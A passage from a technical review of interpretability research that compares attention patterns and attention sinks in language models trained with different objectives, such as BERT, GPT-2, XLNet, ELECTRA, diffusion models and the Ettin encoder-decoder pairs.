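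All the figures in this section that compare language models trained from different seeds come from causal models. BERT may be more or less reproducible than GPT, so comparing the two requires a ceiling for each, which is the similarity between repeated runs of the same model. Researchers could measure the ceiling for masked language modelling without new training by using the MultiBERTs, which are repeated runs of BERT.

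Even with a ceiling, one model per objective is not enough to attribute a difference to the objective, because either model may be an unusual run. A better design is to train several models with each objective and compare the similarity of pairs that share an objective with that of pairs that don't. The researcher then repeats the calculation for every other way of dividing the runs into two equal groups. With two runs per objective there are only three divisions, so the true one will give the largest difference one time in three by chance. Four runs per objective allow 35 divisions, which is enough to meet a 5% threshold.

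The objective may have an effect even when similarity reaches the ceiling. If a new objective lowered the best-match score of one head in eight by 0.4, the layer's average would fall by only 0.05, which variation between runs could easily hide. Such a change is most likely to be missed in the middle layers, where the ceiling is lowest. In those layers, looking for one specific type of head is more likely to detect a change than averaging over all heads.

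The similarity between two runs of the same model on the same text is too strict a ceiling for comparisons between languages. An English and a Finnish model must be compared on translated text, and the change of text alone will lower their similarity. A fairer ceiling would come from two English runs, one given a text and the other a paraphrase of it, with the words aligned in the same way as for the translations. If the English–Finnish score is below the same-text ceiling but reaches the paraphrase ceiling, the difference in text is enough to explain the shortfall.

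## Released models trained with different objectives

Most of the evidence about attention under different objectives comes from already released models. *The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) reviewed 337 studies of what transformers learn about syntax. Only 13% of them looked at both bidirectional and causal models, and BERT and its variants accounted for 58% of the results. Comparing objectives therefore starts with separate catalogues of attention heads, most of them from 2019, when BERT, GPT-2 and XLNet were new.

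### BERT

In *What Does BERT Look At?* (2019), Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues ran BERT-base on 1,000 Wikipedia passages of up to 128 tokens and recorded where its 144 heads attended. Four heads put more than half of their attention on the previous token, and five did the same for the next token. In layers 6 to 10, over half of all attention went to [SEP]. Evenly spread attention would give the two [SEP] tokens in a passage less than 2%. Many heads in the early layers attended heavily to [CLS], and many in the deepest layers attended heavily to full stops and commas.

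Clark and colleagues suspected that attending to [SEP] is a no-op, meaning that it lets a head do nothing when its usual function doesn't apply. In head 10 of layer 8, for example, direct objects attend to their verbs, while words other than nouns mostly attend to [SEP]. Clark and colleagues also computed how strongly the masked-word loss responds to small changes in each attention weight. From layer 5 onwards, where attention to [SEP] becomes high, small changes in that attention have very little effect on the loss. This supports the no-op explanation, although it can't show what would happen if the heads lost access to [SEP] altogether. [SEP] doesn't seem to collect information about the whole passage for other heads to read, because it would then attend widely, and more than 90% of its attention stayed on the two [SEP] tokens. A recent survey, *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), classes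 BERT's attention to delimiters as a sink and still describes it as a no-op.

Clark and colleagues looked for grammar in attention by treating each head as a parser that needs no training. For each word, they took the other word that received the most attention as the head's prediction. They scored these predictions on newspaper text from the Penn Treebank, a collection of sentences with grammatical annotations. No head predicted grammatical relations well overall. The best one found the word that a given word depends on in 34.5% of cases, compared with 26.3% for always choosing the next word. But some heads were very accurate on a single relation. The table compares them with the best fixed rule, such as "choose the next word".

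| Attention in BERT | Best head | Best fixed rule | Position of the attended word in English |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Determiner to its noun | 94.3% | 51.7% | Later |
| Direct object to its verb | 86.8% | 40.0% | Usually earlier |
| Passive auxiliary to its main verb | 82.5% | 40.5% | Usually later |
| Preposition to its object | 76.3% | 34.6% | Usually later |
| Noun to the noun it modifies | 70.4% | 70.2% | Later |
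| Subject to its verb | 58.5% | 45.5% | Usually later |

The last column matters for comparisons with GPT-2 because a causal model can't attend to later tokens. It therefore can't have a counterpart of BERT's determiner head or of its five next-token heads. It could still connect the same words in the opposite direction, for example from "city" back to "a", but a cell-by-cell comparison would treat this as a mismatch because the weight is in a different cell.

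Clark and colleagues also trained a probe, a small parser that used the attention weights of all 144 heads together. Its often-quoted score of 77% is the share of words that it attached to the correct word. That version of the probe also received GloVe vectors, fixed word vectors from an older method, which help determine which heads it relies on for which words. With attention weights alone, it scored 61%. A network that used GloVe vectors and the distance between words, but no attention, scored 58%. The probe with GloVe scored only 30% when most of BERT's weights were random, so the attention patterns contain a good deal of grammatical information that BERT learnt in training.

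Kovaleva, Romanov and colleagues (2019), in *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT*, sorted attention patterns by shape instead. They labelled about 400 patterns by hand, trained an image classifier on them and applied it to BERT models fine-tuned on GLUE tasks. They used five classes:

- Vertical: nearly every token attends to the same few tokens, mostly [CLS] and [SEP].
- Diagonal: tokens attend to the previous or next token.
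- Vertical and diagonal: a mixture of these two.
- Block: tokens attend within their own sentence when the input has two.
- Heterogeneous: the pattern depends on the input and has no fixed shape.

Kovaleva and colleagues expected to find linguistic information mainly in the heterogeneous class, which made up 32% to 61% of the patterns, depending on the task. They treat these figures as upper bounds because the class contains every pattern that didn't fit another class. The figures describe fine-tuned models. On all but one task, fine-tuning changed the last two layers most, so the original BERT may have different proportions in those layers.

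Kovaleva and colleagues used the original BERT to look for heads that link a word to the participants in the situation it describes, such as "agitated" to "he" in "He was becoming agitated". Two heads had average attention weights on these links of about 0.20 and 0.21, above the 99th percentile for all heads. However, one or two of the 144 heads will be above the 99th percentile whatever the heads do. The researchers call their evidence limited.

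### GPT-2

In *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model*, Vig and Belinkov (2019) studied GPT-2-small, which has as many layers and heads as the smaller BERT. On Wikipedia sentences, 57% of its attention went to the first token, and above 97% for some heads. The causal mask explains only part of this, because in a sentence of 28 tokens, about the average in their data, heads that spread their attention evenly would give the first token 14%. They concluded that tokens attend to the first token by default when nothing else is relevant, and they left this "null attention" out of their other measurements.

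BERT and GPT-2 both have attention sinks, but BERT's are mostly on delimiters, while GPT-2's is on whatever word comes first. Dropping delimiters before comparing the two models therefore removes most of BERT's sinks but not GPT-2's. The sinks may also have different causes. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) argues that no single mechanism can explain sinks in all architectures, because each component it identifies in GPT-2 is unnecessary for sinks in other models.

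Vig and Belinkov measured how much of each head's attention connects words that are directly related grammatically. The share was highest in the third to fifth of the 12 layers. But the highest-scoring head, at 0.42, was a previous-token head, which scored this high because 42% of neighbouring token pairs in these sentences are grammatically related. A head that follows position alone can therefore look like a syntactic head, so fixed rules like those in the table above are a useful check. BERT's best heads for particular relations are somewhat deeper, in layers 4 to 9. This is weak evidence that the objective moves syntax to a different depth, because one study averaged over whole layers and the other picked out the best heads.

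Some of GPT-2's deeper heads have specialized functions that suit next-token prediction. In "Australian Maritime Safety Authority (AMSA)", one head attends from the token "AM" to "Safety", whose first letter begins the next token, "SA". Another attends from a comma to the place name before it, as in "Marietta, Georgia", where the city helps predict the state. Vig and Belinkov concluded that the structure of attention is closely tied to the training objective.

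That is plausible, but they had no model with another objective to compare. "Marietta" would also help BERT predict "Georgia" when that word is masked. But GPT-2 predicts "Georgia" at the comma, so the comma has to attend to "Marietta", whereas BERT predicts it at the masked position, so the attention would need to start there. Both models could use the same clue and still have the large weight in different rows of their attention patterns.

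GPT-2 also has four heads that attend from verbs to their subjects, which Ryu and Lewis identified in 2021. Timkey and Linzen (2026), in *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?*, tested whether these heads determine which noun GPT-2 treats as the subject. They used 48 sentences such as "The flower by the bed is", where "blooming" suits the flower and "made" suits the bed. At the verb, they forced all four heads to attend only to the wrong noun, "bed". They then calculated

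σ = (P − P_bed) / (P_flower − P_bed)

where P is the probability of "blooming" when the only options are "blooming" and "made". P_flower and P_bed are the same probability after "The flower is" and "The bed is". A σ of 1 means that GPT-2 treats the flower as the subject, and a σ of 0 means that it treats the bed as the subject.

The intervention lowered the average σ only from 0.94 to 0.72, so GPT-2 still favoured the true subject. It wasn't clear that these four heads mattered more than others. When Timkey and Linzen repeatedly resampled the sentences and compared the subject heads with four randomly chosen heads, the random heads had the larger effect 12% of the time. On a second measure, covering the probabilities of all possible next words, the random heads had the larger effect only 3.5% of the time. The test covers one small model and one type of sentence, but finding subject–verb heads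 in both BERT and GPT-2 is not enough to conclude that they identify subjects in the same way.

The catalogues support the weakest claim of convergence, that the same types of head occur in different models. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) lists previous-token heads in both BERT and GPT-2. It also describes heads that attend to earlier pieces of the same word, which researchers first found in translation models and later in large language models. Other types depend on the input format. *A Multiscale Visualization of Attention in the Transformer Model* (2019) applies the same visualisation tool to BERT and GPT-2, and shows BERT heads that attend within one sentence of a pair or from one sentence to the other. BERT's training included sentence pairs, while GPT-2's objective did not depend on treating two sentences as a pair.

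### XLNet

XLNet is a useful comparison because it is bidirectional like BERT but was trained with permutation language modelling. Yang and colleagues found three attention patterns only in XLNet. In one, each token attends to every token except itself. In another, it attends to tokens at regular intervals, such as every few positions. In the third, it does not attend to anything on its right, although the attention mask doesn't require this.

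All three depend on the distance between tokens, which is why Yang and colleagues attribute them to the architecture rather than the objective. XLNet's attention scores include a term for the relative position of two tokens. BERT instead adds a vector for each token's absolute position to the input, so its heads must compute distances from pairs of positions. Yang and colleagues thought the permutation objective mainly made training more data-efficient, which might not be visible in pictures of attention.

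They didn't test this explanation, and the objective may also have contributed. During pretraining, the vectors XLNet uses for prediction can't use the token at their own position, which resembles the pattern where tokens attend to everything but themselves. XLNet computes these vectors with the same weights as the ones it keeps after pretraining, so what the model learns for one set also affects the other. A model trained on masked words with XLNet's position encoding would help settle the question. If it developed the same three patterns, the permutation objective couldn't be necessary for them.

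### Comparing the three families directly

Wu and colleagues compared all three objectives by running two sizes each of BERT, GPT-2 and XLNet on the same Penn Treebank sentences. They measured how similar the attention in each layer was to that in every other layer, using best-match searches for individual heads, and CKA and two related measures for whole layers. They published the attention results as heatmaps without numerical values, which show which layers are more alike but not by how much.

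Layers from the same model or family were the most similar. GPT-2's layers were all very similar to one another, except for the bottom ones. The first-token sink could explain much of this similarity. It would also explain why the bottom layers differ, because Vig and Belinkov found that GPT-2's first layers pay little attention to the first token.

Individual heads matched better across families than whole layers did. Wu and colleagues took this to mean that different models contain some similar heads, although their full sets of heads differ. We would expect this result if models share common types of head, such as previous-token heads, but in different numbers. However, best-match scores have the weaknesses described earlier, and Wu and colleagues didn't correct for chance matches. The contrast between heads and layers is therefore suggestive, but it doesn't show how many heads have a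 real counterpart in another family.

GPT-2's layers, at every depth, resembled the bottom layers of the larger BERT but were not especially similar to XLNet's. The causal mask creates some distance between GPT-2 and the other two families even without any difference in learning. If a GPT-2 head and a BERT head both spread their attention evenly over the words available to them in a 25-word sentence, their average Jensen–Shannon divergence is already 0.34. The mask doesn't affect the comparison between BERT and XLNet, because both are bidirectional on ordinary text.

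In that comparison, XLNet's lower layers resembled the higher layers of the smaller BERT and the middle layers of the larger one. Wu and colleagues found a similar offset in the representations and suggested that the permutation objective causes it. They also mention parallel work in which BERT needed its higher layers to do well on language tasks, while XLNet needed only its lower and middle layers. These observations suggest that the offset is real, but not that the objective causes it. XLNet's relative position encodings, for example, might let it form certain patterns in fewer layers.

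### What else differs between the families

The training texts differ too. BERT was trained on Wikipedia and books, whereas GPT-2's training text didn't include Wikipedia. Wu and colleagues point out that only models in the same family share training data. Some of the similarity within families may therefore come from the data. The researchers considered it impractical to retrain such expensive models on the same text.

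The families also have different tokenizers, and converting attention to the word level can make identical heads look different. This effect was probably modest here, since BERT's tokenizer split only about 8% of words in Clark and colleagues' data, which included text from the same treebank. A larger problem is that Wu and colleagues had no copies of any model retrained with a different random seed, so it's unclear how similar two BERTs or two XLNets would have been.

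One result suggests that the training objective affects how similar models are, although it concerns representations rather than attention. ELMo is an older model that predicts words from left to right and from right to left. The original version has no transformer layers, but Wu and colleagues also included a transformer version. The transformer version's representations were closer to those of the other ELMo models and GPT than to those of BERT or XLNet. Models with next-word objectives thus resembled one another even when their architectures were very different. The same comparison cannot be made for attention patterns because the original ELMo has no transformer attention heads.

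Some types of head appear even when the training data change. RoBERTa, a later model with nearly the same architecture as BERT, was also trained by masked language modelling, but on more data and without the task of judging whether one text follows another. *Do Attention Heads in BERT Track Syntactic Dependencies?* (Htut, Phang and Bordia, 2019) found that both models have heads that track individual grammatical relations, but no head that parses whole sentences much better than a trivial baseline. *Have Attention Heads in BERT Learned Constituency Grammar?* (Luo, 2021) found heads in the same two models whose attention identifies certain types of phrase much better than baselines do. Both studies concern types of head, so they don't show whether a given head in BERT has a counterpart in RoBERTa.

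*Are Pre-trained Language Models Aware of Phrases?* (2020) builds phrase-structure trees from the attention of several pretrained models without training a parser, assuming that words attend more to other words in the same phrase. Parsing studies like this can cover many models because they need only each model's attention weights and a set of annotated sentences. But they compare each model with human annotations of grammar, not with the other models. Two models can get the same score from very different heads, or different scores because only one follows the annotators' conventions.

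The comparison is no easier with newer models. *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (2026) lists the designs of several models it examines. DeBERTaV3 is an encoder trained with replaced-token detection, ModernBERT is a recent masked language model, and GPT-J is a causal model with 6 billion parameters. In the table, normalisation means rescaling each token's vector to control its size.

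| Model | Objective | Layers | Normalisation | Position information |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERT-base | MLM | 12 | After attention | Absolute, added to the token vectors |
| DeBERTaV3-base | RTD | 12 | After attention | Relative, in the attention scores |
| ModernBERT-base | MLM | 22 | Before attention | Rotary, in the attention scores |
| GPT-J-6B | Causal | 28 | Before attention | Rotary, in the attention scores |

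Every pair of models in the table with different objectives also differs in architecture. DeBERTaV3 and BERT have the same number of layers and the same kind of normalisation, but they encode position differently. Yang and colleagues thought that XLNet's different position encoding was enough on its own to produce new types of attention pattern. ModernBERT and GPT-J share the same kind of normalisation and both use rotary position encoding, which rotates the query and key vectors by an angle that depends on their position, so that their dot product reflects the distance between the tokens. However, they differ in depth, width and attention mask.

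### Replaced-token detection

Literature searches found no study that compares the attention of ELECTRA or DeBERTaV3 with that of BERT or RoBERTa head by head, though one may exist. *Guiding Attention for Self-Supervised Learning with Transformers* (2020) steers an ELECTRA model's attention towards chosen patterns, so it doesn't show which patterns the objective would have produced on its own. The remaining evidence is indirect.

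The closest comparison is *Multilingual Multi-Aspect Explainability Analyses on Machine Reading Comprehension Models* (2021), which tests BERT, ELECTRA and ALBERT on SQuAD, where models answer questions about a passage. The study divides attention into four zones (within the passage, within the question, and from each to the other), then disables these zones in individual layers and measures how much performance drops. In both BERT and ELECTRA, attention within the passage mattered most, followed by attention from the passage to the question. In ALBERT, importance was spread evenly across heads and layers.

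ALBERT, like BERT, learns by predicting masked words, but it reuses the same weights in every layer. In this test, sharing weights made a more visible difference than changing the objective from predicting masked words to detecting replaced tokens. This is weak evidence that attention in BERT and ELECTRA converges. All three models had learnt the same question-answering task, which may have made their attention more alike. Attention within the passage also covers far more cells than any other zone (86% of the total for a 150-token passage and a 12-token question), so disabling it is a much larger intervention. Because the study measures how much each zone matters, two models could get the same ranking with different attention patterns inside the zones.

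Comparisons of representations suggest that any differences may be concentrated near the output. *Are ELECTRA's Sentence Embeddings Beyond Repair?* (2024) compares layers using CKA and finds that the similarity between replaced-token detectors such as ELECTRA and masked language models such as BERT drops in the final layers, even before fine-tuning. The paper attributes this to the training task. This is plausible because BERT's final layers support a choice among thousands of words, while ELECTRA's support a yes-or-no decision about each token. Attention in the final layers might differ for the same reason, but CKA on representations can't show this because a layer's output also depends on the value vectors and the feed-forward network.

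*Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* offers another indirect comparison. It trains probes on the vectors at successive points in each model to recover how many steps apart two words are in a sentence's grammatical tree. The probe worked best roughly two-thirds of the way through BERT (16th of 26 points) and ModernBERT (30th of 46), which were trained with masked language modelling, and DeBERTaV3 (9th of 13), which was trained with replaced-token detection. In GPT-J, a causal model, it worked best at the 8th of 29 points, but GPT-J is also far larger than the others, so the training objective may not explain the difference. The best point was also the 9th of 13 in a version of RoBERTa trained on sentences with shuffled words, which had much less opportunity to learn normal syntax, so peaking at a similar depth is poor evidence that models have learnt the same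 thing.

ELECTRA and BERT do seem to learn similar information about which words fit a context. In the ELECTRA paper, Clark and colleagues converted the discriminator's judgements into predictions of masked words. Let D be its estimate that a word x is original, and let p_G be the generator's probability for that word. For an ideal discriminator, the true probability of the word is

p(x) = D · p_G / (a(1 − D) + p_G)

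where a is a constant that depends on the share of tokens masked. Choosing the word with the highest value gave the right answer 75.5% of the time, compared with 77.9% for BERT. Some of ELECTRA's accuracy comes from the generator, whose probabilities are part of the formula. On the other hand, the formula assumes an ideal discriminator, which may put ELECTRA at a disadvantage. Clark and colleagues suggested using such predictions to study how the two encoders differ, but the scores themselves leave open whether the models reach their predictions through similar attention.

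The base versions of BERT and ELECTRA would be easiest to compare head by head. Both have 12 layers of 12 heads and use the same vocabulary, so their attention patterns can be compared token by token, without converting them to words. Attention to delimiters would be a good place to start. Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues suggested that BERT may treat [SEP] and [CLS] differently from other tokens because they are always present and never masked. Replaced-token detection also leaves delimiters intact, while any ordinary word might be a substitute. If the suggestion is right, ELECTRA should have strong delimiter sinks too. Finding them would show that the two models share this type of pattern, but would be little evidence about the heads that track grammatical relations, which would need to be matched separately.

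## Experiments that change only the training objective

Released models differ in data, architecture and training length as well as in objective, so researchers must train new models to isolate the effect of the objective. Even then, switching from masked to causal language modelling usually changes the attention mask too, because a model that predicts the next token must not be able to attend to it. Most controlled experiments therefore test the objective and the mask together.

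### Three objectives on the same data

In *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019) trained three transformers, each with 6 layers of 8 heads, on English sentences from a translation dataset. One model translated the sentences into German, one predicted the next token and one predicted masked tokens. All three started from the same initial weights. The control isn't perfect, since the translation model also learnt from the German sentences, and the masked model trained for a fixed million steps while the others trained until they stopped improving. But the findings held for other random seeds, for smaller datasets and for English–French data.

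Voita and colleagues compared representations, not attention patterns. Representations differed much more between training objectives than between random seeds for the same objective. The translation and masked models' representations were more similar to each other than to the causal model's. Voita and colleagues give two possible reasons, which the experiment can't separate. Both models process the whole sentence, and both need to retain information about the word at each position, whereas the causal model needs to predict the next word.

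Attention need not differ as much as the representations do, because a head uses only a small part of each representation. In these models, a token's vector has 512 numbers, while a head's queries and keys have 64 each. Two models could differ in most of the vector and still match in the part that a previous-token head uses.

One experiment does involve attention directly. Voita and colleagues prevented all other tokens from attending to a chosen token in one layer, then measured how much the other tokens' vectors changed. Rare words generally had more influence than frequent ones. Their influence was extreme in the first layer of the translation model and in every layer of the causal model, but not in the lower layers of the masked model. They suspected that masked training, which hides or replaces some words, discourages a model from relying on a word before it has enough context. They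 tested this by retraining the translation and causal models with 10% of the input words replaced at random, and the extreme influence of rare words disappeared.

This is good evidence that corrupting the input changes how much information tokens pass to one another, even when the objective and mask stay the same. It's weaker evidence about attention patterns, because a token's influence depends on its value vector as well as its attention weights. In earlier work on translation models, Voita and colleagues found a first-layer head that tends to attend to the rarest word in a sentence. They later suggested that this head is probably a product of overfitting. Checking whether the head disappears when the input is corrupted would connect the two results.

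### Symmetric and directional weights

*The underlying structures of self-attention* (Saponati, Sager and colleagues, 2025) studied the weights that produce attention patterns. A head's query and key matrices always act together, so they can be combined into one matrix, W = W_q W_kᵀ. If x and y are the row vectors for "York" and "New", the score from "York" to "New" before scaling is xWyᵀ.

Saponati and colleagues show that when "New" helps to predict "York", training adds a multiple of xᵀy to W. Masked training also rewards the reverse dependency, which adds a similar multiple of yᵀx. Together, the two updates are roughly symmetric, so they raise the scores in both directions by about the same amount. Causal training rewards only one direction, and Saponati and colleagues prove that this imbalance tends to give a few columns of W unusually large values. Those columns correspond to features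 of the token that receives attention, so a few of its features can dominate the scores.

They measured symmetry with

s = 2(‖S‖² − ‖N‖²) / ‖W‖²

where S = (W + Wᵀ)/2 is the symmetric part of W and N = (W − Wᵀ)/2 is the rest. The score is 2 for a perfectly symmetric matrix and about 0 for a random one. Released bidirectional models had higher symmetry scores than causal models in every family they examined. The same difference appeared when they trained 12-layer models from scratch in both modes, on each of three datasets. This is the most direct evidence that the objective and mask affect the parts of the network that compute attention.

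But symmetric weights don't imply symmetric attention patterns. Suppose the score between "York" and "New" is 2 in both directions. If York's other four scores are 0 and New's other four are also 2, the attention weight from "York" to "New" is 0.65, but the weight from "New" to "York" is only 0.20. The heads in a bidirectional model also can't all be close to symmetric. A previous-token head needs a high score from "York" to "New" but not from "New" to "York", and BERT has several such heads.

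The starting weights also affect how symmetric W becomes. When Saponati and colleagues made W symmetric before masked training, it lost some of its symmetry but still ended up more symmetric than in models that started from ordinary random weights. On Wikipedia text, the 12-layer model that started with a symmetric W reached the ordinary model's final loss in 20% fewer passes through the data and finished with a slightly lower loss. The same objective can therefore produce measurably different attention weights in models that predict about equally well.

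### Why softmax attention produces sinks

Attention sinks are the best-studied case of how training affects an attention pattern. *Sink-Aware Pruning for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) credits Xiao and colleagues with the usual explanation for sinks, which is that the softmax must distribute all of a token's attention even when nothing in the text is relevant to the head.

A head that attends to earlier mentions of the same place has no match when it processes "city" in "New York is a city". If all five attention scores are 0, each word receives 0.2 of the attention, and the head adds the average of five irrelevant value vectors to "city". The softmax can't reduce all the weights to zero, but the head can get almost the same result if one token, such as "New", has a value vector close to zero. With a score of 5 for "New" and 0 for the others, "New" receives 0.97 of the attention and each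 of the other words less than 0.01, so the head adds almost nothing.

The head can still respond to a relevant word. If one of the other words had a score of 8, it would receive 0.95 of the attention and the share of "New" would fall to 0.05. The sink acts as a threshold, because a word has to score higher than the sink to have much effect on the output.

A good sink has to be available wherever a head might use it. In a causal model, the first token is the only one that every position can attend to. It also attends only to itself, so its vectors don't depend on the rest of the text. BERT's delimiters are also available to every position, because they are always present.

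Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, found the expected properties in Llama 3 8B, a causal model. After the first few layers, the first token's value vectors are much shorter than those of other tokens, so attending to it adds little. Its keys are also short, which would normally lower its scores, but they point in nearly the same direction as the other tokens' queries, so the scores are still high.

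### What makes sinks appear, move and disappear

To find out what causes sinks, Gu and colleagues trained many small causal models, usually changing one part of the training at a time. They trained their standard model, which has 10 layers of 8 heads, on 5 billion tokens. They counted a head as having a sink if the first token of a 64-token text received more than 0.3 of the attention, averaged over all positions. A causal head that spreads its attention evenly would give that token 0.07. About 18% of the standard model's 80 heads had a sink.

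Two experiments changed the attention mask along with the loss. In one, the model could read the first five tokens but didn't have to predict them. An attention sink still formed, but it could be on any of those five tokens instead of always on the first. In the other, each token could attend only to a fixed number of preceding tokens. The first token was still a sink for tokens that could attend to it, but for later tokens, the earliest token within reach did not become a sink in its place. Being available is therefore not enough to make a token a sink. When that number was small, no sinks formed.

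Gu and colleagues also varied weight decay, which they treat as part of the loss. The share of heads with sinks rose from 15% without weight decay to 41% at a strength of 0.5, then fell to almost zero at a strength of 5, where the model predicted text badly. Bali and colleagues found that weight decay also made heads match better between reruns. Since sinks inflate the cosine similarity of attention patterns, extra sinks might explain some of that improvement.

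Attention sinks disappeared when Gu and colleagues trained models on much less text for the same number of steps. The data also affected which token became the sink, even when the objective stayed the same. When the first two tokens of every training text were random, 14% of heads had a sink on the second token and only 2% on the first. When the same token always appeared in second or third place, that token became the sink.

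**Changes to the attention formula.** Gu and colleagues gave each head an extra learnt key with a value vector of zero, so that the head could put attention there, adding nothing to its output, instead of on a real token. They also replaced the softmax with a sigmoid, which turns each score into a weight between 0 and 1 independently of the other scores.

| Attention formula | Heads with a first-token sink | Validation loss |
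| --- | --- | --- |
| Softmax | 18.2% | 3.73 |
| Softmax with an extra key whose value is zero | 0.0% | 3.72 |
| Sigmoid, weights rescaled to sum to one | 30.2% | 3.74 |
| Sigmoid, weights not rescaled | 0.4% | 3.70 |

In the second model, 73% of heads had a sink on the extra key instead. When Gu and colleagues gave that key a large fixed value vector, so that attending to it did affect the output, sinks returned to the first token. Both results support the explanation that heads use sinks to avoid adding anything to the output. The two sigmoid models show that sinks arise at least partly because attention weights must sum to one. For the model without rescaling, Gu and colleagues rescaled the weights afterwards to count its sinks in the same way. In models with a billion parameters, removing the sum-to-one requirement also reduced the share of heads with sinks, from 45% to 2%, and raised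 the loss only from 3.07 to 3.10.

These experiments weaken the case that sinks are evidence of convergence between objectives. BERT and GPT-2 both have sinks, but both also use softmax attention, which encourages sinks under any objective that leaves some heads with nothing relevant to attend to. Two causal models can also predict text about equally well when one has many sinks and the other has almost none. Gu and colleagues trained no models with masked language modelling or replaced-token detection, so we can't tell from their results how either objective changes the number of sinks.

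### Sinks in diffusion language models

Masked diffusion language models let researchers look for attention sinks in large models that don't use causal attention. Their objective is close to BERT's, except that training masks anywhere from a few tokens to nearly all of them. To generate text, the model starts with a row of [MASK] tokens and replaces them over many steps.

Rulli, Petruzzi and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Language Models*, examined three such models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. All three had sinks, but the sinks didn't have to be at the start of the text, and many moved during generation:

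- LLaDA-8B, which its developers trained from scratch, often has sinks on punctuation, whitespace or end-of-text tokens. A sink typically stays in place for several steps and then vanishes. In some heads of the deepest layers, masked tokens attend to one sink and unmasked tokens to another.
- Dream-7B, which started from the weights of a causal model, often has a sink on the rightmost [MASK] token. The sink moves left as the model fills in the text.
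- MMaDA-8B, which also handles images, has fewer sinks, and they mostly stay in place.

The [MASK] token accounted for 37% of the sinks found in LLaDA and 32% in Dream. On average, about half of the positions being generated are still masked, so these percentages aren't clear evidence that heads prefer [MASK]. The definition of a sink is also uncertain. Rulli and colleagues require a token's average incoming attention to exceed that of the other tokens by 3, but an average of attention weights can't be greater than 1, so they must have used a different scale or threshold.

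They attribute the difference between LLaDA and Dream partly to Dream's causal starting weights. This is possible, but the models also generate text differently. LLaDA fills in one block of text at a time from left to right, which may be why its sinks tend to move right, while Dream can fill in any position. Dream also predicts each token from the position before it, as a causal model does. A controlled test would compare two versions of one diffusion model, one trained from causal weights and one from random weights.

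Rulli and colleagues then blocked attention to the strongest sinks in each head and measured accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems. They included Llama 3.1 8B, a causal model, for comparison.

| Sinks blocked | LLaDA-8B | Dream-7B | MMaDA-8B | Llama 3.1 8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 76% | 82% | 54% | 85% |
| 1 | 75% | 79% | 53% | 2% |
| 5 | 73% | 78% | 54% | 2% |
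| 10 | 55% | 75% | 37% | 1% |

Blocking a single sink ruined Llama's accuracy but barely affected the diffusion models, and the results on programming problems were similar. Rulli and colleagues suggest that diffusion models have other paths for information when a sink is unavailable. They also point out that these models fill in only the tokens they predict with the most confidence at each step, so they can postpone predictions that the missing sink has disrupted.

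The comparison isn't controlled, because Llama and the diffusion models differ in training data, objective, attention mask and method of generation. The intervention also differed. In the diffusion models, Rulli and colleagues found the sinks at one step and blocked them at the next, when a moving sink may already have shifted. In Llama, they chose the sinks using only the last token's attention. The contrast is large enough that these models probably do depend on their sinks to different degrees, but the difference can't be attributed to the objective.

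*One Token Is Enough* (2026) reports that the moving sink in a diffusion model is consistently the token with the smallest norm, or vector length, and that the same holds for sinks in causal models. If the sink's value vector is among the short ones, the head adds little when it attends there, just as in Llama 3. The two kinds of model may therefore use sinks for the same purpose, even though they put them in different places and their attention patterns don't match cell by cell.

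### Paired encoders and decoders

*Seq vs Seq* (Weller, Ricci and colleagues, 2025) introduced Ettin, which is probably the best available set of models for a controlled comparison. Ettin has a masked encoder and a causal decoder at each of six sizes, from 17 million to 1 billion parameters. Both models in a pair have the same number of layers and heads, and were trained on the same text, up to 2 trillion tokens, with nearly the same recipe. The only differences are the objective and the attention mask. The release also includes more than 200 training checkpoints, so researchers could compare when each type of head appears.

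A literature search found no study that compares attention within the Ettin pairs, though one may exist. Such a study would avoid most of the problems with comparing BERT and GPT-2, but it would still have to account for the causal mask. It would also need a seed ceiling, the similarity between models that differ only in random seed, which can't be measured with one encoder and one decoder of each size. Rerunning the smallest pair a few times would provide one with comparatively little compute, since those models have only 7 layers of 4 heads. Layers with local attention should be compared separately, because Gu and colleagues found that small attention windows prevent sinks.

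Ettin could also show whether a model's first objective has lasting effects. Weller and colleagues trained finished decoders further as encoders, generally on 50 billion tokens, and did the reverse with finished encoders. The converted models did worse than models trained on the right objective from the start. On MNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, an encoder with 400 million parameters beat a converted decoder with a billion. Comparing attention patterns before and after conversion would show which heads kept their old patterns.

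*A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining* (2026) compares ModernBERT models whose training was continued either with masked language modelling throughout or with a causal phase followed by a masked one. Both versions finish with the same objective and bidirectional attention, so their attention patterns can be compared cell by cell without a difference in masks. A difference larger than the variation between seeds would be a lasting effect of the causal phase.

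Smaller experiments are easier to repeat but may not be suitable for studying attention sinks. Vicentino (2026), in *Autoregressive vs. Masked Diffusion Language Models*, trained one causal and one masked diffusion model, both with 12 layers of 12 heads, on the same 50 million tokens of children's stories. The study compares training speed and generated text, not attention. It uses a single seed, and the diffusion model has 32% more parameters. The causal model began to overfit after 14,000 steps, while the diffusion model was still improving at 20,000, so it's unclear when in training their attention should be compared. The causal model may not have sinks, since Gu and colleagues found that they disappear with too little training text.

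None of these controlled studies includes replaced-token detection. *ModernBERT or DeBERTaV3?* (2025) comes closest by training ModernBERT on the dataset of CamemBERTaV2, a French model based on DeBERTaV3, but the two models still differ in architecture. The ELECTRA paper's controlled comparison of masked language modelling and replaced-token detection measured only GLUE scores. Repeating it with several seeds and comparing the attention heads would isolate the effect of the objective better than any comparison of masked and causal models, because masked language modelling and replaced-token detection both use bidirectional attention.

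## Models trained separately on different languages

A multilingual model uses the same weights for every language, so a previous-token head that forms on English text is also there when the model processes Finnish. Two models trained separately on English and Finnish share no weights, so if both have previous-token heads, each must have learnt them independently. This makes separately trained models a stricter test of convergence. But they have different tokenizers and usually come from different developers who used different kinds of text. These differences make the models harder to compare, so most of the evidence is indirect.

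### Chinese and French models on English tasks

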